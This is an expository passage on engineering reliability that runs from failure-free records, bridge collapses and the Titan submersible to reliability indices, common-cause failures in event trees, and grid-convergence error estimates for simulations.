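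Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to a development method that has succeeded every time. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no earlier knowledge. A firm with ten successes out of ten would have an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. This estimate is probably too low for a firm that builds ordinary bridges, because it can draw on mechanics and on thousands of bridges built by others. Littlewood and Strigini consider it optimistic for software, since the next project may differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter.

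Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the lowest failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject some engineers' reading of their work, that nobody can ever demonstrate a rate below some fixed number, such as one in 10,000 demands. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, but engineers then have to ask whether the simulation is accurate and whether they can trust the program that checks the answers. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier.

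### How jetliners get past the limit

Airliners nevertheless seem to be roughly as reliable as regulators demand, and they have flown enough hours for the record to show it. Downer calls this the aviation paradox.

Officially, engineers test the parts of an aircraft and then combine the results. If each of two identical units has one chance in 10,000 of failing during a flight, and they fail independently, the chance of both failing is one in 100 million. This lets engineers claim a reliability they could never test directly. But the units may not fail independently. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. An engine can also explode and damage the rest of the aircraft.

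Downer argues that regulators get accurate answers because they really rely on the record of earlier aircraft. They check how similar systems have performed, judge that the changes will do no harm, and expect about the same reliability from the new aircraft. This works because manufacturers change the basic design very little. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were expected to save weight and fuel, but Downer says airliner manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades.

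A stable design also makes it worthwhile to investigate accidents in detail. Boeing collects lessons from aircraft in service in a volume that its designers consult when planning a new airliner. Many of these lessons are too specific to stay useful if the design changed much, so Downer thinks a manufacturer that switched to a very different kind of aircraft would have to start learning almost from the beginning.

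His main example is Concorde, which flew at about twice the speed of sound and needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted down for landing. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, which made about 50,000 flights in total. Before the crash near Paris in July 2000, Concorde had never had a fatal accident, and many people took this as a sign that it was very safe. By the 3/n rule, that record could only show that the crash rate was below about one in 17,000 flights, a limit far higher than the known rate for ordinary airliners.

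Downer puts Concorde's reliability after the crash an order of magnitude below that of more conventional airliners. That is a lot to conclude from one accident. If Concorde's true rate had been one crash in a million flights, it would still have had about a 5 percent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights. The record is evidence that Concorde was less safe, but it doesn't establish by how much.

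Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to build up a comparable record, and Downer concludes in *Rational Accidents* that aviation's methods transfer to other technologies much less easily than people assume. A record also depends on the people who make and maintain the product. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer finds the accident ominous because such a simple manufacturing or maintenance error endangered a flight. Decades of safe flights by older 737s are weaker evidence about a new one if workers at the factory have become less careful.

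### Bridges stretched beyond their record

Henry Petroski, a civil engineer at Duke University, argued that success leads bridge designers into trouble. In *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004), he described a cycle in which a major type of bridge fails about every thirty years. The idea came from Paul Sibly, whose 1977 doctoral thesis, according to American Scientist, dealt with failures caused by extending existing designs to new situations. Sibly and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, published a paper the same year. Brady writes in *The 30 year failure cycle* that they examined 143 accidents.

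Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse Kind of* lists the five collapses behind the theory: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the West Gate in 1970. The gaps between them are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years.

The Dee Bridge in Chester, England, carried trains on cast-iron girders strengthened with wrought-iron bars. Engineers had used such girders for shorter spans, but each span at the Dee was 98 feet long. One girder broke under a train and five people died. Thomas Bouch had built successful iron viaducts before his Tay Bridge in Scotland, which was nearly two miles long. He made no special allowance for wind, and the highest spans fell in a storm with a train on them.

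The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction and killed 75 workers. Its main span of 1,800 feet was only about 5 percent longer than those of the Forth Bridge in Scotland, which had stood since 1890. But the Quebec design was much lighter, and its engineers had lengthened the span from 1,600 feet without properly recalculating the weight. The load compressed the bottom members until they buckled. The West Gate Bridge in Melbourne also collapsed during construction, killing 35 people, when thin steel plates in its hollow girders buckled. A bridge of the same general type had failed at Milford Haven in Wales a few months earlier.

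Enlarging a design can turn a minor effect into the main danger. Doubling every dimension of a bridge multiplies its weight by eight but the cross-sectional area of its members by only four, so the stress from its own weight doubles. A slender column made twice as long but no thicker buckles under a quarter of the load. Sibly found that the collapses came during periods of longer spans, more slender structures, lower factors of safety or growing confidence in analysis, often in combination.

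Koen's advice to make small changes does not prevent this. Ten successive increases of 10 percent make a span 2.6 times as long, even though each new bridge may look close enough to the one before. Novel Investor's *To Engineer is Human*, a set of notes on Petroski's book, quotes his warning that engineers do not necessarily learn anything from success except how to repeat it without change. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, adds that engineers seem to have paid least attention to past failures during long periods of rapid technical progress, such as the one from the 1840s to the 1930s.

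The evidence for a thirty-year cycle is much weaker than the evidence that stretching a design is dangerous, because nobody specified the five collapses in advance. If major collapses happened at random, on average once every thirty years, four gaps in a row would all fall between 28 and 33 years only about once in 75,000 tries, but those odds don't account for choosing the collapses afterwards. There are more than 400 million ways to choose five accidents from 143. Only a few of the accidents were famous disasters, which narrows the choice, but the theory leaves out some of those, including the collapses of a suspension bridge at Angers in France, which killed more than 200 soldiers in 1850, and of the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio, which killed 46 people in 1967.

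Petroski explained the interval by the time it takes for a new generation of engineers to replace those who remember the last disaster. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge Troubled Waters* reports that he predicted a catastrophic failure of a major cable-stayed bridge around 2000.

The predicted collapse did not happen, but London's Millennium Bridge, a very shallow suspension footbridge, swayed alarmingly when it opened in June 2000. AISC (2006), the American steel construction institute, blames designers for not re-examining the assumption that pedestrians push down on the deck but not sideways. Each step also pushes slightly to the side, and people on a moving deck adjust their walk in ways that can increase the sway. Nobody died, and the bridge was closed until engineers had fitted dampers.

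Petroski counted footbridges as the latest example of the cycle. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that the date might still be in the range. But that bridge was a forty-year-old truss with undersized connecting plates, not a new type pushed to its limit. The theory is little use for predicting dates if a swaying footbridge and an old truss seven years late can both count as confirmation. The Millennium Bridge does fit the older and more modest claim, because its designers applied a familiar assumption to an unfamiliar shape.

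### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, departed from tried designs much more abruptly. Most deep-diving submersibles carry their crew inside a metal sphere, because water pressure stresses the wall of a thin sphere half as much as the wall of a cylinder with the same radius and thickness. OceanGate's Titan instead had a five-inch-thick carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium domes at the ends. The cylinder had room for more people, and carbon fibre is light.

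Carbon fibre had a good record in aircraft, but the cabin air in an airliner pushes outward and stretches the hull. At the depth of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres, water pushes inward at nearly 400 times atmospheric pressure. Under that compression, layers of carbon fibre that have separated can buckle.

OceanGate never had Titan classed, which would have meant an independent society checking its design, construction and condition against published rules. In 2018 members of the submersible industry warned the company that its experimental approach could end in catastrophe. OceanGate replied publicly the next year that classification slowed innovation and that operator error caused most accidents. The company had a point about innovation, since the existing rules drew mainly on experience with metal hulls, but a lack of experience with other materials is a reason for more testing, which an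 outside surveyor could have insisted on.

On June 18, 2023, Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck, killing all five people aboard. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in August 2025 that the deaths were preventable, and blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. In October 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board reported that the company's engineering process had failed to establish how strong and durable the hull was. It also found that layers of the hull had separated after a dive in July 2022, when people heard a loud bang as Titan surfaced. Sensors had recorded a change in the hull, but OceanGate misinterpreted the data and kept using Titan.

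OceanGate told passengers in its waiver that 13 dives had reached the depth of the Titanic. Even if those dives had been independent trials, 13 successes would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of failure was below about 21 percent per dive. They were not independent, because one dive could weaken the hull for the next.

OceanGate also relied on the sensors to warn the pilot in time to surface, which would have been a chance to retreat in Koen's sense. But a pilot near the Titanic needs hours to surface, and a damaged hull can collapse in a fraction of a second. The best chance to retreat came after the 2022 dive, when the company could have taken Titan out of service.

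OceanGate combined a new kind of hull with poor testing, so the loss of Titan doesn't show that every departure from existing designs is reckless. In 2019 another submersible, Limiting Factor, began diving to almost three times the depth of the Titanic. No commercial submersible had repeatedly gone so deep, but Limiting Factor carried its crew in a titanium sphere, and a classification society had approved the vessel after extensive testing.

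### Which features the record covers

When engineers base a new design on an old one, they can check whether the old design's record covers each feature that the new one's safety depends on. They can ask whether the feature has been in service at the same size, under the same loads, in the same surroundings and for the same length of time, and whether people made, used and maintained it in the same way.

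The answers determine which hours count. Suppose a pump has run for a million hours without failing, but only 1,000 of those hours were in seawater. For a ship, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per 1,000 hours, not 3 per million, unless the engineers have good reason to think that salt makes no difference. Downer gives an example from the Vietnam War, where humidity and changing troop discipline undermined much of the US Army's reliability data for its rifles.

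Similarity is harder to judge for software. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar building an automatic landing system is to building electronic flight controls, and they know of no convincing way to measure this. A small change in a program can greatly change what it does, while making a beam slightly thicker usually has a small effect.

Engineers also have to check how a changed feature affects the unchanged ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to another part that wasn't designed to carry it. The second part's past performance then no longer shows that it will hold under the new load.

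Boeing 737s had flown since the 1960s, and their record was good evidence about much of the 737 MAX's airframe, but not about its new software, which no earlier model had carried. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed its handling at steep angles, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software acted on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

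## Calculating the probability of failure

Reliability engineers try to calculate a part's probability of failure from how much loads and strengths vary. A factor of safety alone is not enough to calculate that probability, and a service record without failures only puts an upper limit on it.

### One factor, different chances of failure

In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, Freudenthal (1961) pointed out that strength and load both vary, so the ratio between them varies too. A single factor of safety marks only the middle of that range. He wanted engineers to measure safety by the probability of failure instead, and he thought that designing for zero probability of failure was as unrealistic as designing a structure to last for ever.

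The steel rod has an average strength of 200 kilonewtons and an average load of 100. It fails if its strength minus its load is below zero. On average this difference is 100. If strength and load vary independently, and each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 20, the standard deviation of the difference is √(20² + 20²), or about 28. Zero is then about 3.5 standard deviations below the average, and the rod's chance of failure is about 2 in 10,000.

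If the load is more erratic, with a standard deviation of 40 kilonewtons, the factor of safety is still 2, but zero is only 2.2 standard deviations below the average, and the chance of failure rises to about 1.3 in 100. If the load's standard deviation were only 10, the chance would be about 4 in a million. To make the rod with the erratic load as safe as the first one, the designer would have to raise its average strength to about 258 kilonewtons, a factor of nearly 2.6.

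The number of standard deviations is the reliability index, usually written β. If the strength has mean R and standard deviation s, and the load has mean Q and standard deviation t, then

β = (R − Q) / √(s² + t²)

For independent normal distributions, the probability of failure is the area under the standard bell curve more than β standard deviations below its centre. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives a rough rule that this probability is about 10 to the power −β when the index β is between 1 and 4. For the first rod, the rule gives 3 in 10,000.

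Some loads on buildings are easier to predict than others. In 1980 the National Bureau of Standards published a proposal for American building loads by Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell. They estimated that the standard deviation is typically 10 percent of the average for a structure's weight and 37 percent for the strongest wind load in fifty years. If a heavy concrete roof and a light roof have the same factor of safety and must carry the same snow, the heavy roof is less likely to fail, because more of its load is its own weight, which the designer can predict.

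A single safety factor can mislead even more when two loads oppose each other. In an example from the National Bureau of Standards, a structure's weight puts one edge under 400 pounds per square inch of compression, while the wind puts it under 500 of tension. The net tension is 100, and the material can take 200, so the factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load is only 20 percent higher than expected, the net tension doubles to 200 and the edge reaches its limit. Engineers have blamed this kind of design for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

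### From a target index to separate factors

Engineers seldom have enough data to know the full distribution of a load or a strength. Cornell (1969), in *A Probability-Based Structural Code*, proposed a code that needed only averages and standard deviations and treated doubts about workmanship and simplified analysis as extra scatter. When engineers calculate a probability of failure from a reliability index without knowing the distributions, they call it "notional", meaning it is useful for comparing designs but not for predicting how many will fail.

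The simple formula was flawed because it could give different answers for the same condition for failure, depending on how the engineer wrote that condition. The National Bureau of Standards illustrated this with a steel beam. The index is 3.97 if the engineer compares the bending moment the beam can resist with the moment on it, but 4.28 if the engineer compares the steel's yield stress with the stress in the beam.

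Later methods avoid this by treating the index as a distance. The engineer plots the combinations of load and strength, measuring each quantity in standard deviations from its average. A boundary separates the combinations in which the part survives from those in which it fails. The index is the shortest distance from the average combination to the boundary, and this distance does not depend on how the engineer writes the failure condition.

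The nearest point on the boundary, often called the design point, also provides the factors for a code. For the first rod, load and strength are both 150 kilonewtons at this point, which is 1.5 times the average load and 0.75 times the average strength. A code could therefore require designers to multiply the average load by 1.5 and the average strength by 0.75, and to check that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load. A rod that just passes has an index of 3.5, provided the standard deviations are still 20.

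If the standard deviation of the load is 40 and the code writers want the same index, the factors become about 2.3 on the load and 0.88 on the strength. The load gets the larger adjustment because it is more uncertain than the strength.

With several loads, the rule a designer has to satisfy is

φR ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …

Here R and the Qs are the strength and loads that the code specifies, each γ is a load factor, usually above 1, and φ is a resistance factor, usually below 1. European codes instead divide the strength by a partial factor, which has a similar effect. The committee that writes the code works with the probabilities, so the designer only has to multiply and add.

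For a floor, the National Bureau of Standards team recommended multiplying the structure's weight by 1.2 and the load from people and furniture by 1.6. Where wind is the main load, the factors are 1.2 on weight, 1.3 on wind and 0.5 on people and furniture. The team assumed that the worst combination occurs when one load is at its highest in fifty years and the others are at ordinary levels, since the loads are unlikely to peak together.

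Where weight helps to hold a structure down, the team's rule multiplies the weight by 0.9 and the wind load by 1.3. In the example of the stretched edge, this gives a net tension of 650 minus 360, or 290 pounds per square inch. The material can withstand only 200, so the design that seemed to have a safety factor of 2 fails the check.

### How code writers chose the targets

The mathematics does not determine how high the index should be. In a process engineers call calibration, the National Bureau of Standards team calculated the index for parts that just met the codes of 1979, looked at the averages, and chose load factors that would keep safety at about the same level.

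The old codes were very uneven. Steel parts in tension had an index of about 2.5 and typical steel beams about 3.1. Concrete beams with the minimum reinforcement against shear had an index of 2.0, while some brick walls built under inspection reached 7.4. A steel beam in Los Angeles had an index of 1.5 in an earthquake.

The team set the target index at 3.0 for weight combined with people or snow, 2.5 where wind was involved and 1.75 for earthquakes. If the distributions were normal, the chances of failure over fifty years would be about 1.3 in 1,000, 6 in 1,000 and 4 in 100. The team did not claim that society had accepted a thirtyfold higher risk from earthquakes than from crowds, which would be strange. The lower index did not seem to be causing problems in buildings. Cladding and neighbouring parts may share the load, which the calculation ignores, and the simplified rules for wind and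 earthquakes may overstate the forces. The team kept the difference and left it to the profession to justify or remove.

A calibrated code therefore depends on the record of older buildings, as the factor of safety did. Probability lets code writers spread safety more evenly, but they still judge how much is enough by what has been acceptable so far. This works less well for a new kind of structure with no established level of safety to copy.

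European codes set a higher target, an index of 3.8 over fifty years, which corresponds to about 7 failures in 100,000. To test how closely designs meet it, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated the index for 810 design situations involving steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations. Under the simplest of the three permitted rules for combining loads, the average was 3.74, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000. A designer who follows this code therefore still can't tell how safe a particular part is.

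Much of the spread comes from using a single factor of 1.5 for wind, snow and people, although these loads differ in how uncertain they are. Köhler and colleagues tried separate factors of 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for people and furniture, and lowered the factor on permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.19. This roughly halved the standard deviation of the index, from 0.46 to 0.24. They regard the result as preliminary because the figures depend on their assumptions about the loads and materials. They also note that nobody has reported more failures in countries that use the other two rules, although the average index there is only about 3.5.

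### Event trees and shared causes

Under structural codes, engineers mostly check one part at a time. But a disaster at a nuclear or chemical plant usually involves several failures together, and engineers estimate how likely it is by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of events that could lead to the disaster, estimate the probability of each step and combine these probabilities.

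Suppose a nuclear plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in ten years on average, and has two diesel generators to keep the cooling pumps running. To estimate how reliable a generator is, engineers can use a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. A generator might have a 4 in 1,000 chance of not starting, a 3 in 1,000 chance of running out of usable fuel and a 3 in 1,000 chance of overheating. Any one of these would stop it, so the chances add up to about 1 in 100.

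An event tree works forwards from the loss of the grid. The first branch is whether the first generator runs, and if it fails, the second branch is whether the second generator runs. If the generators fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 times 1 in 100, or 1 in 10,000. The plant would then lose all power about once in 100,000 years.

Suppose that one in ten of each generator's failures has a cause that would also stop the other one, such as bad fuel in a shared tank. Each generator still has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is about eleven times as high as it would be if their failures were independent.

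| After the grid fails | Independent generators | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| First generator runs | 99% | 99% |
| First fails, second runs | 0.99% | 0.89% |
| Both fail | 0.01% | 0.11% |

The plant would now lose all power about once in 9,000 years. A third generator of the same kind would hardly help. If all three were independent, the chance of losing them together would be one in a million, but if bad fuel can stop all three, that chance stays at about 1 in 1,000. Giving one generator its own fuel, or adding a power source that doesn't use diesel, would be better.

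In March 2011, an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all of its emergency diesel generators. The generators could back each other up if one had a mechanical fault, but not if a flood reached almost all of them.

Loads can have a shared cause too. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, considers a column supporting six floors, each fully loaded 1 percent of the time. If the loads change every hour and are independent, the chance that all six floors will be full at once at any time in fifty years is about one in a million, and designing the column for that case would waste material. But Thoft-Christensen warns that this result depends on the floor loads being independent. If the building is a warehouse that fills up before Christmas, all six floors will be full together almost every year.

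Drawing the trees can help engineers notice a shared cause, because the same fuel tank will appear under both generators. They still have to think of the tank, and they rarely have much data on how often it would stop both machines. In the example, the assumption that one failure in ten is shared matters more than anything the engineers know about a single generator.

### Rare loads and gross errors

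Nearly all failures of a well-designed part come from the far ends of the distributions, where there are few observations. Curves other than the normal might also fit. Loads such as the strongest wind of a year often follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail. If the load on the first rod follows this distribution, with the same average of 100 and standard deviation of 20, the chance of failure is about 2 in 1,000, ten times the earlier figure.

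Records are often too short to show which curve is right. If the load is a yearly maximum, fifty years of records would contain, on average, 0.3 loads above 150 kilonewtons under the normal curve and 1.1 under the Gumbel curve. An engineer who found one such load, or none, could not rule out either curve. The National Bureau of Standards team acknowledged that structural engineers rarely have enough data to estimate more than an average and a standard deviation.

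This objection is serious if the result is treated as a failure rate, but it matters less for comparisons. Under either curve, the rod with the erratic load has a much higher calculated probability of failure than the rod with the steady one. Committees that use the index to even out safety levels across a code need little more than such comparisons, as long as they make the same assumptions throughout.

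Gross human error is harder to account for, because the calculation usually assumes that builders follow the design. It also assumes that the formula for the structure's strength is right, which is a separate problem for anyone who relies on computer models. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a workshop mistake halves the rod's average strength, leaving it equal to the average load. A rod with this defect has an even chance of failing, so the possibility of the mistake adds 5 in 10,000 to the original failure probability of 2 in 10,000.

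If the designer raises the rod's intended strength from 200 to 250 kilonewtons, the calculated chance of failure drops to about 6 in 100 million. With the mistake included, the chance is still about 2 in 10,000. The thicker rod is safer, but a client who sees only the calculated figure would think the rod is thousands of times safer than it is.

Vrouwenvelder divides hazards into those that engineers foresee and deal with, those that are known in principle but that engineers overlook or ignore, and those that nobody could foresee. Reliability calculations mostly cover the first group. He interprets the probabilities as degrees of belief, because there is too little data to treat them as frequencies. He says that in principle they could express every kind of uncertainty, but that in practice engineers also rely on quality assurance and on robust structures, which can lose a part without collapsing.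 Engineers can estimate the chance of an unknown hazard, but the estimate may be little more than a guess, and such judgements can differ widely, as NASA's estimates of the shuttle's risk did.

### Using both methods

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two methods complement each other. In their view, probabilistic risk assessment is most useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure would help. For most applications, though, too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, says that safe design in general has to cope with such dangers as well as reduce the estimated probability of injury.

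The generators and the rod illustrate this division of labour. The event tree shows that a separate fuel supply would help more than a third generator, even if every probability in it is somewhat wrong. No factor of safety would have shown that. The thicker rod gives some protection against the workshop mistake even if nobody has estimated how often it happens.

The argument has two difficulties. Extra strength does little against some of these dangers, as the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge showed. And without a probability, engineers have to choose the size of the safety factor from the record of similar designs or by judging how much protection is worth paying for.

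Engineers were combining safety factors with probability calculations long before philosophers compared the two methods. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed choosing an allowable risk and then applying an "uncertainty factor" for incomplete information and imperfect knowledge. The committees that write modern codes also combine methods, calculating a reliability index where they have data and otherwise using judgement.

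### Safety hidden in the codes

Some of the safety in ordinary buildings comes from simplifications in the codes rather than from the stated factors. Code writers keep their formulas simple and tend to err on the side of overestimating loads and underestimating strengths. They also check parts one at a time, although, as TUM's *Structural design code of the 21th century* explains, other parts of a structure can sometimes take over when one fails. (TUM is the Technical University of Munich.)

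In *On the edge of structural code development*, Teichgräber (2024) formally defines the first of these effects. He takes a structure designed to the code and calculates its probability of failure twice, once with the code's own models and once with ideal models in which only random variation remains. Comparing the two results reveals the hidden safety. It varies between structures because the same formula can be very conservative for one building and about right for another.

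Nobody needs to know how large this reserve is as long as every designer uses the simple formulas. But designers who want to use less material, in a European Union that uses more than 1.2 billion tonnes of building materials a year, can replace the code's wind formula with local wind records and wind-tunnel tests. Teichgräber shows that a better model makes failure more likely by removing the cautious bias, but less likely by reducing the error in individual cases.

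Either effect can be larger. Suppose a designer gives each rod twice the strength of the estimated average load, and the true average is 100 kilonewtons. A simple formula gives 120 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 from one building to the next, while wind-tunnel tests give 100 with a standard deviation of 5. The load itself and the strength of the steel each vary with a standard deviation of 20. The reliability index is about 4.0 with the formula and 3.3 with the tests, so switching to the tests saves a sixth of the steel but makes failure about sixteen times as likely. If the formula's estimates had a standard deviation of 20, its index would be 2.9, and switching to the tests would save the same amount of steel and make the rods safer.

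Engineers run into the same problem with old bridges. When a bridge fails the standard check, they often analyse it again with a more detailed model, and many bridges then pass. Some of these bridges are strong enough, and the simple model was too conservative. Others may pass only because the detailed model has removed a reserve that was making up for something else. Teichgräber proposes adding another partial factor whenever engineers use an advanced model, chosen to keep average safety unchanged. This factor can be below 1 if the new model is accurate enough to justify using less material.

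## Estimating the error in the calculation itself

A detailed model helps a designer only if somebody knows how far wrong its answers can be. Suppose a computer calculates that the highest stress in a steel bracket is 102 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²), and the design code allows 103. If the calculation is within 0.5 N/mm² of the true stress, the bracket passes. If it could be 5 N/mm² too low, nobody can tell whether the bracket is strong enough, even if the program prints the stress to six decimal places.

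A crude approximation can be good enough if it comes with a bound on its error. Archimedes could not calculate π exactly, but he proved that it lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7. A wheelwright who uses 22/7 to cut an iron tyre therefore knows that the tyre will be at most about 0.06 percent too long.

Zipay and colleagues hold that the factor of safety does not cover faulty analysis. If they are right, engineers have to bound the errors in a calculation separately.

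### Four sources of error

To calculate the stress in the bracket, a program divides it into many small pieces, which together form a grid or mesh, and solves the equations approximately for each piece. The result can be wrong for several reasons, and each needs its own check. The programmer may have made a coding mistake. The pieces may be too large to capture how the stress changes around a bolt hole, which causes discretisation error. The real load may differ from the number the engineer typed in. The equations may not describe the real bracket, which is model error.

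| Source of error | Example in the bracket | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Coding mistake | A wrong sign in the program | Solve a problem with a known answer |
| Discretisation error | Pieces too large near the bolt hole | Repeat the calculation on finer grids |
| Uncertain inputs | A load that could be 10 percent higher | Vary the inputs |
| Model error | Equations that ignore yielding | Compare the result with an experiment |

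Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means finding coding mistakes and estimating numerical errors, to check whether the program solves the chosen equations correctly. Validation compares the results with experiments to check whether those equations were the right ones.

Few realistic problems have a known exact answer, which makes coding mistakes hard to find. Roy recommends working backwards from an invented answer, a technique called the method of manufactured solutions. Suppose a program should solve the equation u″ = f, where u is the temperature along a bar and f depends on the heat supplied at each point. The tester picks u = sin x and differentiates it twice to get −sin x, then enters f = −sin x with the matching temperatures at the ends of the bar and checks whether the program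 returns sin x. The heating doesn't have to be realistic, because the test concerns only the mathematics.

The program's answer will differ from sin x because the program still divides the bar into pieces, but theory predicts how fast the error should shrink as the pieces get smaller. With a second-order method, halving their size should cut the error to about a quarter. If the error only halves, there is probably a mistake in the code, even if the output looks fine. Roy ranks this test as the most rigorous of four, and ranks asking an expert whether the results look right as the least rigorous.

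Varying the inputs is simpler. If the stress in the bracket is proportional to the load, and the load could be 10 percent higher or lower, the calculated stress of 102 could be anywhere from about 92 to 112. A finer grid is not worth using until somebody learns more about the load.

### Three grids and an extrapolation

Engineers can estimate discretisation error without knowing the exact answer by checking how the result changes as the grid gets finer. *Successive Procedure for Solution Verification Based on User Needs* (Weinmeister and Sanjaya, 2024) traces the method to Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician who published it in 1910.

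If the grid is fine enough, the calculated result f depends on the spacing h roughly as

f = f₀ + Chᵖ

Here f₀ is the result the program would give with infinitely small pieces, C is a constant and p is the order of convergence, which describes how quickly the error shrinks. Because f₀, C and p are all unknown, the engineer needs results from three grids.

Suppose three grids, each with half the spacing of the last, give stresses of 112, 104 and 102 for the bracket. The stress falls by 8 at the first refinement and by 2 at the second. Under the formula, each halving of the spacing divides the change by 2ᵖ. Here the change is divided by 4, so the observed order p is 2.

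By the same formula, the estimated error on the finest grid is the last change divided by 2ᵖ − 1, which is 2/3, or about 0.67. Subtracting this from 102 gives an extrapolated stress of about 101.3. The estimated errors on the three grids are about 10.7, 2.7 and 0.67, each a quarter of the one before.

NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, advises against simply quoting the last change, here 2, as the error, because the change depends on how much finer the new grid was. If the engineer had reduced the spacing by only about a tenth in the last step, the two results would have differed by about 0.14, but the finest result would still be wrong by 0.67.

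Patrick Roache, an American specialist in fluid dynamics, turned Richardson's estimate into an error band called the grid convergence index:

GCI = F × |f₂ − f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

In this formula, f₁ is the result on the finest grid, f₂ is the result on the next finest, r is the ratio of the two grid spacings, and F is a safety factor. Roache suggested an F of 1.25 with three grids and 3 with two. With two grids, the engineer cannot measure the order and has to take it from theory. Engineers usually express the index as a percentage of f₁.

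For the bracket, the three-grid factor gives a band of 0.83 on either side of 102, so the highest plausible stress is 102.83 and the bracket passes. An engineer who had run only the two finer grids would get a band of 2.0, so the stress could be as high as 104, which is over the limit. The extra calculation on a coarse grid takes little computing time, and here it avoids the need to add steel to the bracket.

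Roache wanted a standard way of reporting, so he used a factor of 3 to scale every study to what doubling the grid would have shown. With a second-order method and half the spacing, the factor cancels the 3 in the denominator, and the band equals the difference between the two results.

The NPARC Alliance works through a real case, the air inlet of a supersonic aircraft. Three grids gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 for the share of the air's pressure that the inlet preserves. The observed order of convergence was 1.79, compared with a theoretical 2, and the error band was about 0.1 percent.

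The tutorial then checks whether the grids were fine enough for Richardson's formula. It divides the index for the two coarser grids by the index for the two finer ones, adjusts for the order, and gets 1.002, where 1 is ideal. This check proves very little, because the order came from the same three results. The ratio therefore always equals the finest grid's result divided by the middle grid's, and those two will be close in almost any calculation that is converging. For the bracket, the ratio is 102 divided by 104, or 0.98.

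A fourth grid is a better test. If the formula holds for the bracket, halving the spacing again should give 101.5, and a result of 100.9 or 101.9 would show that something was wrong. Weinmeister and Sanjaya point out that the American standard for such studies requires four grids to show that the order is constant, but engineers tend to stop at three. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid makes eight times as many pieces, so a fourth grid can take much more computing time.

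### Why the error estimate needs a margin

Richardson's formula leaves out smaller terms, so the estimated error of 0.67 is only approximate. If the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, a band of that width would miss the exact solution of the equations about half the time. Engineers widen the band with a safety factor and generally want it to contain that solution in 95 percent of cases.

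The factor of 1.25 came from experience, much like the aircraft factor of 1.5. *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation* (Xing and Stern, 2010) reports that Roache and a standards committee justified it with more than 500 cases from dozens of research groups, but published no statistical analysis. When Logan and Nitta tested a version of the index on structural problems, its bands were closer to 68 percent confidence than to 95 percent. But they had only 18 grid solutions from three problems, and they recommended a far larger sample.

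Xing and Stern took 17 earlier studies of fluids, heat and structures in which the right answer was known, either exactly or from a very accurate calculation, and found 329 sets of three grids whose results converged steadily. Richardson's formula overestimated the error by about 56 percent on average when the observed order of accuracy was lower than theory predicted, and underestimated it by about 11 percent when the order was higher.

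An order that is too high is the more dangerous case because it looks like unusually good convergence. Suppose the three grids had given 112, 102.5 and 102. The changes are 9.5 and 0.5, so the observed order is about 4.2, and the three-grid band shrinks to 0.035. A second-order method should not converge that fast, and the small last change may be a coincidence. *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Phillips and Roy, 2014) describes a stricter version of the index that would cap the order at 2 here and use a factor of 3. The band would then be 0.5, about 14 times as wide. Weinmeister and Sanjaya warn that engineers who follow the standard procedure can accept the narrow band.

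Xing and Stern proposed a factor that depends on how far the observed order is from the theoretical one. It is 1.6 when the two match and rises to 18 when the observed order is twice the theoretical one. For the original bracket, the factor of 1.6 gives a band of 1.07, so the highest plausible stress is 103.07, just over the limit. In their comparison, only this method reached 95 percent reliability, but they were testing their own proposal on steadily converging results.

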